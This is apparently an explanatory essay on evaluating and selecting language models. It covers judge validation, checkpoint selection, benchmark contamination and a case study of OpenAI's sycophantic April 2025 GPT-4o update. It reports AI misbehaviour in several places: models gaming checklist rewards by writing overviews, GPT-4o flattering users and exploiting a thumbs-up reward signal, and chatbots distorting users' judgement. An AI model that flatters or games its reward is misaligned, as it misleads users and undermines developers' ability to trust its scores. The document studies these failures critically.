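*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) shows that how good a reward model looks can also depend on which test a team checks after training. The experiments started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, which wrote two answers to each prompt. A reward model or an AI judge marked one as better, and DPO trained the chat model towards that answer. In the paper's own method, the judge uses a checklist written for the prompt, with questions such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?"

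The table gives results on two instruction-following tests. IFEval uses a program to check mechanical requirements, and its loose version tidies up the answer first. InFoBench counts how many requirements the answer meets in a more open-ended request. The ranks are from the original RewardBench in July 2025.

| Training signal | IFEval, loose | IFEval, strict | InFoBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
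| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model, ranked 4th | 75.8 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model, ranked 24th | 73.8 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| AI judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| AI judge with a checklist | 77.3 | 72.6 | 84.1 |

Skywork improved the model on InFoBench and on two general chat tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and beat the checklist method by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. It made the model worse on strict IFEval and on FollowBench, another instruction-following test, but the IFEval score rose when the program tidied the answers before checking them. Someone who feeds answers into other software needs the strict format and would reject the Skywork version, while someone who only reads them might prefer it.

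The reward models' ranks were little help, since ArmoRM ranked 20 places below Skywork but did better on InFoBench and strict IFEval. Both come from different model families than Qwen, which may have hurt them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the AI judge was a larger Qwen model and, without a checklist, did worse than both reward models on InFoBench.

### Agreeing overall and choosing within a prompt

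Developers often validate an AI judge by correlating its scores with a trusted reference over a large set of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this can be misleading if the judge's job is to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

The main experiment uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four answers from various set-ups of Meta's Llama models, and each answer comes with a reference score. The judge, GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its correlation with the reference was 0.47, which many teams would accept. But it picked the best of the four answers only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg also reports recovery, which is

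(quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

Recovery was 21.0%, so the judge captured about a fifth of the gain that perfect choices would have brought.

Prompts differ in difficulty, and a judge can earn a high correlation just by recognising which ones get good answers. In this invented example, the quality scores for the first prompt are Landesberg's own illustration, and the second prompt is the same but harder:

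| | Quality of the four answers | Judge's score for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy prompt | 0.90, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 | 80 |
| Hard prompt | 0.40, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 30 |

Over the eight answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.94 with quality. But the scores don't distinguish between answers to the same prompt, so the judge's pick is random. On the easy prompt, a random pick has an average quality of 0.74, although one of the answers has a quality of 0.90.

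The same calculation explains the real result. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. If r_b is the correlation between the prompts' average scores and r_w is the correlation after subtracting those averages, the overall correlation is

r = r_b √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_w √(0.26 × 0.19).

Landesberg measured r_w as 0.27, so the last term is only 0.06. If the judge's scores within each prompt had been pure noise of the same size, the overall correlation would still have been 0.41.

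Coarse scoring made the choice harder. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg showed the judge two answers and asked which was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a matched set of 7,000 pairs, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raises the recovery figure. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, full pairwise judging did worse than scoring each answer separately.

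Bad answers also make a judge look more accurate than it is in ordinary validation. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. Validating a judge on an early and a late checkpoint likewise overstates how well it can choose between neighbouring ones.

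Stronger judges had less of this problem. Among five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 19%. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The reference scores are only a proxy for what users think of the answers.

RewardBench 2 avoids the main problem because it only compares answers to the same prompt, so a reward model gets no credit for knowing which prompts are hard. This may be one reason RewardBench 2 scores predicted so well how reward models would do at picking among 16 answers.

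### Why ranking whole models is different

A judge that chooses badly within a prompt can still rank checkpoints correctly, because its errors partly cancel over many prompts. Suppose checkpoint A gives a better answer than checkpoint B on 60% of prompts, and the judge identifies the better answer only 55% of the time. It then votes for A on

0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.51

of prompts. On one prompt, this is hardly better than a coin toss. Over 500 prompts, A gets the most votes about 67% of the time, and over 5,000 prompts about 92%. A judge that has to pick an answer for one user gets no such benefit from having seen many other prompts.

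This works only if the judge's errors don't favour either checkpoint. Suppose the judge is biased towards long answers and B writes longer ones, which lowers A's share of the votes from 51% to 48%. B then wins about 81% of the time with 500 prompts and nearly always with 5,000, so adding prompts makes the wrong choice more likely.

Malik and colleagues found a bias of this kind in reward models. They had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models from each model family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, and the effect was statistically significant. It would matter to a team comparing a checkpoint trained on its own model's answers with one trained on a competitor's.

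Landesberg thinks overall correlation is often suitable for ranking whole models. But when every model answers the same prompts, a judge's knowledge of which prompts are hard doesn't help rank them, because a hard prompt lowers all the models' scores together. A more direct check would be to have the judge and people each rank a few models, then compare the two rankings.

### Twenty-two merged checkpoints

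Most benchmark averages don't depend on a judge's taste, but a team still has to decide what to do when they rank models differently. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) document such a decision in unusual detail in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. Their model, Soofi S, has about 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens of text. The benchmarks closely follow those of Olmo 3, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

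Near the end of training, the team had a checkpoint ready to release. It continued the run with a falling learning rate, saw no clear improvement and ruled out the extra checkpoints as candidates. It then tried merging, or averaging the parameters of several checkpoints, as rewarded soups does with separately trained models. Parameters vary somewhat randomly from one checkpoint to the next, so their average may be closer to the middle of the region they are moving in.

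Droste and colleagues made 22 merges. Some gave equal weight to as many as 16 checkpoints, others gave more weight to later ones, and several mixed just two. The team compared the merges with the original checkpoint on four measures: loss on English and on German text, in bits per byte (lower is better), and average accuracy on multiple-choice tests in each language. The table compares the original checkpoint with the merge that had the best average rank, an equal mix of 13 late checkpoints.

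| Measure | Original checkpoint | Best-ranked merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English loss | 0.4390 | 0.4396 |
| German loss | 0.3656 | 0.3637 |
| English accuracy | 77.39% | 77.28% |
| German accuracy | 80.10% | 80.34% |
| Average rank | 9.25 | 3.00 |

The merge was slightly better than the original on German and slightly worse on English, so neither dominated the other. Seven merges had a better average rank than the original. The team kept the original anyway, because no merge was better on every measure and they had already trained further on long documents from that checkpoint.

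The apparently decisive gap in average rank is mostly an effect of how many similar merges were compared. The original dropped many places on the German measures because many nearly identical merges scored slightly better. If only the table's two candidates had been compared, each would have ranked first on two measures and second on two, giving both an average rank of 1.5.

Keeping the original unless another candidate beats it on every measure requires no weights, but the result depends on which candidate came first. If the team had started with the merge, the same rule would have kept the merge. Earlier in the project, the team had used average rank to choose among 12 mixtures of training data, and the winning mixture did not have the lowest German loss. For the merges, the differences were so small that either choice was defensible. The paper does not estimate the noise in the four measures,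 so even the direction of the differences is uncertain.

### Scoring checkpoints on their hardest examples

Evaluating every checkpoint on a benchmark takes time. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a checkpoint instead by its rewards on the questions that were hardest for the model in the last 100 training steps. The method uses records that reinforcement learning produces anyway, since the model writes eight answers to each question during training and the program logs their rewards and probabilities.

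The measure of difficulty is the model's log loss on its own answer, calculated like validation loss but with that answer in place of a reference text. The program averages this loss over the eight answers to each question and keeps the questions with the highest averages, typically the top 3% to 10%. If H is this set of questions and R_s is the average reward for question s, the checkpoint's score is

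Score = (1/|H|) Σ R_s,

with the sum running over the questions in H. The reasoning is that most checkpoints do well on easy questions, so only the hard ones separate them.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on three sets of maths problems, with three random seeds each and ten checkpoints per run. They compared their rule for picking a checkpoint with four others: the average training reward, the reward on a separate validation set, the last checkpoint, and the average reward on the questions with the highest rewards. They tested the chosen checkpoints on four maths tests, which gave 12 comparisons across the three models for each training set. By their count, the new rule was best in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12, and the runners-up were best in 4, 2 and 3. Validation reward, the standard choice, was not best in any comparison on one of the training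 sets.

But the team chose the percentage of hard questions by accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four tests. The new rule had or tied for the highest average in 8 of 9 cases on MATH-500 and in 13 of 27 on the other three tests. The second result is still better than the one in five expected from a rule picked at random if there were no ties, but many of the differences are small. On AMC 2023, a contest with at most 50 questions, a lead of 5 points means two or three more correct answers per run.

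The score is based on little data. A window of 100 steps with eight questions per step contains 800 questions, and the score uses only 3% of them, or 24. If the average rewards of those questions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.06, which could easily exceed the true difference between neighbouring checkpoints. Each checkpoint's score also comes from different questions, so a batch of harder questions can lower it. Earlier versions of the model wrote most of the answers, because the window ends just before the checkpoint. But the method takes almost no extra compute, so a team could use it to choose a few checkpoints to evaluate properly.

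### What choosing the peak adds

Papers on reinforcement learning often report a model at its best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measures how much the choice of checkpoint affects the results. It studies a training method that restarts a half-written solution from an intermediate step and compares the outcomes to learn which steps matter. The paper tests four rules for choosing the step, two of them new, on three language models in both maths and programming. Each of the 24 training runs is evaluated every 20 training steps.

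The paper calculates its results in three ways:

- at the checkpoint with the best average over all the tests
- at a different checkpoint for each test, whichever was best on that test
- at the same fixed step for every run in a group

Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each test raised scores over the fixed step by 1.98 points for the older methods and 1.71 points for the new ones. It raised them by 0.52 points on average over the single best checkpoint, so the single best checkpoint must have scored about 1.3 points above the fixed step. Choosing separately for each test is the hardest rule to defend, because the reported scores are a combination that no single model achieved.

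Some of the 1.3 points may be a real difference rather than selection bias, because some runs could have been better at their peak than at the fixed step. Evaluating the chosen checkpoints on fresh questions would separate the two effects, but the paper uses the same tests to select checkpoints and report their scores.

A point or two is enough to change some of the conclusions. In maths training with OLMo-3-7B, one of the new methods led the best older method by 23.3 to 20.7, and a new method still led under all three rules. But on programming with Qwen3-4B, the four methods were within a point of each other, and an older one took the lead at the fixed step. Peak selection helped the older methods slightly more overall, so it did not create the new methods' advantage. The older methods also had more chances to score high on OLMo-3-7B maths, since the team evaluated them 20 and 23 times and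 the leading new method only 17 times.

### How little fifty questions can tell

A small validation set makes these problems worse. Suppose a team tries three merges on 50 questions, and they answer 12, 10 and 5 correctly. The first merge looks more than twice as good as the third. The 95% confidence intervals say how much the scores support that:

| Correct answers | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
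| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 4% to 21% |

If all three merges were equally good, scores at least this uneven would occur about one time in six, according to a chi-squared test. Comparing only the first and third merges, as if each had been tested on a separate set of 50 questions, gives a p-value of 0.11.

The team can learn more from the same 50 questions by comparing which ones each merge solved. Suppose the first merge solved all five questions that the third one solved, plus seven others. If the two were equally good, one of them would win all seven of the questions on which they differ only 1.6% of the time, although this figure should be higher because the team picked the best and worst of three merges. If the first merge also solved everything the second one did, those two would differ on only two questions, which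 is too few to show which is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 24% and 20%, the team would need about 1,700 questions per merge if each merge were tested on a separate set.

In the experiments on restarting solutions, the models made 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, a school maths contest. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck on each problem, but they can't show whether a checkpoint that does well on these problems would do well on others.

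### Problems that people found by looking

Larger test sets reduce noise but don't fix errors in the tests themselves. The reports on these models describe several such errors, which people found by inspecting data or answers. After the release of Soofi S, outsiders read through one of its published training sets and found paraphrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test the team was using for evaluation. GPQA has no separate training questions, but its only file is labeled "train", and the team's program had selected files by that label.

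The contamination was not visible in the benchmark curves. Accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the last stages of training, while scores rose by 18.3 points on a coding test and 9.0 on a science test. Choosing a checkpoint by an average that included GPQA would have rewarded memorisation of its questions. Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and now check each training set against the original description of the benchmark it came from.

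The team also had to correct a maths test. The first settings cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens or at the first blank line, so Soofi S often didn't reach its final answer and scored 9.8. When the team removed the blank-line rule and allowed 4,096 tokens, the score rose to 79.4. Under the first settings, a checkpoint that gave answers without showing its working would have outscored one that solved more of the problems.

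Scores can also rise because a model exploits gaps in the criteria. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models trained on checklist scores sometimes wrote a general overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and suit its context.

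## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who read a model's answers sometimes notice a fault that its scores don't reflect, and the developer then has to decide whether to trust the readers or the scores. OpenAI had to make this choice in April 2025 for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It trusted the scores and released the update, but withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users. OpenAI later published a postmortem, and reporters interviewed many of its employees, so outsiders know more about this choice than about most others.

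### From many variants to HH

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the postmortem, explains that staff test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and then review it. The review has four main parts:

- automatic tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality
- "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use
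- safety tests, which can block a release and mostly concern harm by malicious users
- A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

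Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day.

Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

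The previous version, GG, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG because an older version would have lacked recent gains in maths, science and coding. So OpenAI made a second trade-off that week, keeping gains in skills it could measure and accepting sycophancy, which it had no release test for.

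The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some thought the model felt slightly off. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference matters because a specific fault is a much better reason to delay a release than vague unease. OpenAI's postmortem also does not mention HH, GG, or a choice among several finalists, and it describes the restored version only as more balanced.

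The handful of finalists may not have been a Pareto front, and neither OpenAI nor The New York Times calls it one. Suppose three versions score (90, 90), (89, 89) and (99, 60) on intelligence and safety. The first and third form the Pareto front, because the first dominates the second. A team looking for high scores on both measures would instead keep the first and second. OpenAI has not published the finalists' scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether HH dominated the others.

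### How the new reward changed the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models on a combination of rewards, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

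Changes that look harmless one at a time can still combine badly, as in this invented example. Suppose a user describes a poor business idea, and the starting model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one. The existing rewards score the frank answer 0.20 higher. With β = 0.1 in the earlier formula for the ideal trained model, training makes the frank answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the flattering one. Now suppose three changes to the training each reduce the frank answer's reward advantage by 0.08.

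| Changes made | Frank answer's advantage | Share of flattering answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 12% |
| One | 0.12 | 23% |
| Two | 0.04 | 40% |
| All three | −0.04 | 60% |

Each change alone raises flattery by 11 percentage points, and all three together raise it by 48. A team that measured flattery would notice the rise after even the first change. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it could have seen the benefits of each change without seeing the rise in flattery.

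OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published how it weighted its rewards or how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, that the training put too much weight on conversations users liked.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o learned to exploit that model. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, and someone who asks for an opinion of their own poem has a stake in the answer that a paid rater reading a stranger's poem lacks.

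Data from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, also suggests that thumbs-up ratings can reward the wrong answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to look for conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably penalise risky ones either.

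The ratings come only from people who chose to give them. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI. But a few users reported regret after sending a message that Claude had written, and a thumbs-up given before they sent it could not reflect that regret.

### Whether people prefer flattery

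Controlled experiments since 2025 have measured how much people like flattering models and how the flattery affects their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that took their side, and half to one that disapproved of what they had done.

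People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and the effects on judgement were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

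The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because most people would dislike the harsh alternative. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that they instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They did not include a neutral version, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

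Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model. They wrote a version of GPT-4o's replies without any stance and used a second AI step to remove remaining praise. In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model, in random order and without labels. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering model, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

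The same researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a model had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, and a control group had none. People with the flattering model ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or neglect sleep.

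*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. The paper attributes people's enjoyment of flattering chatbots mainly to validation, and their more extreme and certain opinions mainly to one-sided facts. Participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones were highly biased.

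Other experiments suggest that people like flattery only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI model, a version told to be more flattering, or neither, and made a final choice.

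The ordinary model was already sycophantic, being 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. But talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made their answers slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Apparently the useful information in its replies outweighed the flattery. Of 249 researchers surveyed in advance, 82% had predicted that AI would push people further apart.

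The more flattering version raised the bias from 29 points to 59 and mostly cancelled the benefit, though it did not push people further apart than no chat at all. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence (p < 0.10) that fewer wanted to use it again.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar limit. About 400 people used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. When a simulated user pressed each version to accept wrong answers to factual questions, accuracy was 81.9% for a version told to put accuracy first, 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and there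 was no clear difference between versions in the quality of people's final emails.

These results suggest that people dislike criticism and enjoy some support, but that ordinary models may already flatter about as much as most people want. If so, it is puzzling that HH won its A/B test, since it was more flattering than GG. One possible explanation is that HH learned to flatter from examples that users had liked, whereas researchers produced flattery by writing instructions. HH may therefore have flattered more skilfully, or flattered only the people who enjoyed it.

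### What the A/B test missed

Another explanation is that users preferred HH for different reasons. An A/B test compares whole models, and this update also changed memory and data. Lambert suggests that HH may have been a far better assistant for most purposes, failing only in personal reflection and debate. The published accounts don't show whether this is true, because OpenAI has not broken down the A/B results by type of conversation.

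Averages also hide rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Suppose a new model had one extra such conversation in every 1,000, and every affected user pressed thumbs-down instead of thumbs-up. The approval rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points, and a one-point gain elsewhere would hide the drop. The real drop would be even smaller, because many affected users like the answers.

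Some of the people harmed never rate the model. If ChatGPT persuades a user not to apologise to a friend, for example, the friend is harmed too, but only the user can rate the response.

Users in an A/B test also see only their own conversations. A user may believe the model when it calls their business plan brilliant, but the praise is much less convincing once thousands of other people post that it said the same about theirs. This may be partly why the complaints began only after the full release, although the people who complained may also have had different tastes from the average user.

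A larger test would not have fixed any of these problems. It would have made OpenAI more confident in the same choice, as more data does with a judge that favours long answers. With 100,000 users per version and a true return rate of 50%, the measured rate already has a standard deviation of only 0.16 percentage points.

### Blocking a release on a tester's judgement

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised that faults in behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a release as other safety problems can, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests and let volunteers try some updates early.

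The first two changes would probably have stopped HH, but how many sound updates they would also hold back depends on how often testers raise false alarms. Lambert points out that slightly odd models are common and that it is hard to identify what is wrong with them. OpenAI has not published its own figures, but suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones. In 100 updates, they would flag 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so only 23% of flagged updates would be faulty. Blocking every flagged update would hold back the 27 sound ones, while ignoring the testers would release the 8 faulty ones.

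An easier response is to delay the release for a few days and test whether the unease is justified. Staff could have given HH and GG a few hundred bad business plans and counted how often each praised them. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

A sycophancy score could have kept GG on the Pareto front even if HH had beaten it on every other measure. It would also have measured how much sycophancy OpenAI was accepting when it went back to GG.

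Deciding how much sycophancy should block a release is harder. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions about language research 71.7% of the time, and even the version told to put accuracy first agreed 54.8% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret because the users were sometimes right. A sycophancy score is also only a proxy for harm, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that a measurably sycophantic model could still improve people's decisions.

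Giving volunteers early access can help find faults such as flattery, because people who volunteer to test software may be more likely than most to notice it and complain, and only a few need to do so. Their average rating would be a poor guide to what most people want, though, because volunteers are not typical users.

### Choosing short-term metrics by long-term results

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A company that wants to do this needs short-term measures that predict long-term results, because waiting months to judge every update would be impractical.

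Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, describe a way to build such measures, which they tested on a large recommendation system. The long-term goal, or "north star", was the number of people who used the product each day. It was a poor guide in short experiments because it rarely moved by a statistically significant amount. Among 70 other metrics, those that moved more readily tended to be worse at predicting the long-term result. The method looks for the best compromises between these two properties:

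1. Collect past experiments. The team used 300, each of which compared a changed version of the product with the existing one for 30 days. The long-term result was the effect on daily users over the last seven days.
2. Measure each metric's sensitivity, which is the share of experiments in which it moved significantly. To estimate the noise, the program splits users into about 100 groups and compares the two versions within each group.
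3. Measure how well the metric's short-term movements correlate with the long-term results across all the experiments.
4. Combine several metrics into one proxy, Z = Σ ωₘXₘ, where Xₘ is the percentage change in metric m and the weights ωₘ are positive or zero and add up to 1.
5. Search for the weights that give the best combinations of sensitivity and correlation. The most effective search divided sensitivity into 14 ranges and found the highest correlation within each.
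6. Choose one proxy from the resulting Pareto front and check it on new experiments.

Searching within ranges can find unsupported points, which a weighted sum of sensitivity and correlation would miss. To choose one proxy from the front, Zito and colleagues use statistical properties and what they call product considerations. To compare proxies, they also calculate a score from the experiments in which the long-term result was significant. It is the number of times the proxy moved significantly in the right direction, minus the number of times it moved significantly in the wrong one, divided by the number of such experiments. They illustrate it with 1,000 simulated experiments:

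| Proxy in the short term | Long-term fall | No clear long-term change | Long-term rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fell | 34 | 203 | 3 |
| No clear change | 15 | 571 | 5 |
| Rose | 0 | 93 | 76 |

The proxy was right 34 + 76 = 110 times and wrong 3 times. There were 133 significant long-term results, so its score is (110 − 3)/133, or 0.80. The score leaves out the middle column, which includes the 93 of the proxy's 169 rises that came with no clear long-term change. In the real experiments, Zito and colleagues found that daily use in such cases still moved in the proxy's direction on average.

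They then tested a proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. It moved significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of daily users. It also detected 72% of the significant long-term changes, compared with about 40% for the short-term count, and never moved significantly in the wrong direction. In other analyses, significant moves in the wrong direction occurred in fewer than 1% of experiments.

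This method, copied exactly, would not have prevented HH's release. It aims for daily use, and HH did well in the A/B test partly because people came back to it daily. A proxy for daily use would probably have favoured HH sooner and with more confidence.

OpenAI would need a different long-term goal, and satisfaction with the chatbot may not be the right one. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people consistently found the flattering model more helpful than the neutral one and increasingly felt that it understood them. The harm appeared in their answers to a question about their social lives. To detect a difference of that size (0.2 standard deviations) 80% of the time, a company would need about 390 people per version to answer the question. Three hundred experiments would need about 235,000 people, or four times as many if the effect were half as large. A company with hundreds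 of millions of users could run such surveys, but it would first have to decide which parts of people's lives to ask about.

Past experiments are also a weaker guide once a company trains on the metric. The method assumes that new experiments resemble old ones, and Zito and colleagues recalculate their proxy every five or six months in case the relationship changes. A thumbs-up may have been a good sign that became less reliable once models were trained to get it.

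They also recommend a holdback, which keeps some users on the old version long after a launch. OpenAI withdrew HH too quickly for a holdback to help. It would have been more useful for GG, which became the default again and stayed in use. OpenAI could have compared GG users' later experiences with those of people on an older version.

### GPT-5 and the personality settings

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. A team of psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. But many users wanted GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users had lost a model their work depended on. Within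 days, Altman said that GPT-4o would return and that removing it so suddenly had been a mistake.

By late 2025, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had promised this choice after withdrawing HH, saying that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

There is a good case for giving people the model they ask for. They know things about their lives that OpenAI does not, and many adults who enjoy a warm chatbot come to no harm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, concludes that sycophancy can be harmful, harmless or even beneficial. Taking away a model that someone relies on can also do harm, which is why Platformer argues for several months' notice. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45% of people chose a neutral or challenging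 model, and they would benefit from a choice too.

The case against letting users choose is that they often can't tell what they are choosing. Participants in several of the experiments described flattering models as objective or unbiased, so someone who picks one may think they are getting honest advice. As with the harmlessness weight, the choice can also hurt other people. The people most at risk may be the most attracted to flattering models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that developers need to change the models themselves.

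Much of the conflict would disappear if users could choose a model's tone without also choosing how readily it agrees with them. In one experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues wrote the same flattering and critical replies in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. This suggests that a "friendly" setting could be fairly safe if it changed only the style. That may be hard to achieve in training. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their own earlier work showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

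OpenAI also had commercial reasons to give users what they wanted. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the accompanying memo's goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

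## Choosing among private variants on Chatbot Arena

A company can collect votes from people other than its own users by entering unreleased models in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. The scores come from people's choices, so they can reflect qualities that no training loss measures, such as checkpoint D's clarifying questions. In early 2025, researchers found 27 private Meta models on the site. They argued that developers who test many variants and publish only the best one get inflated ratings. The site's organisers replied that the inflation is small and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

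### From votes to ratings

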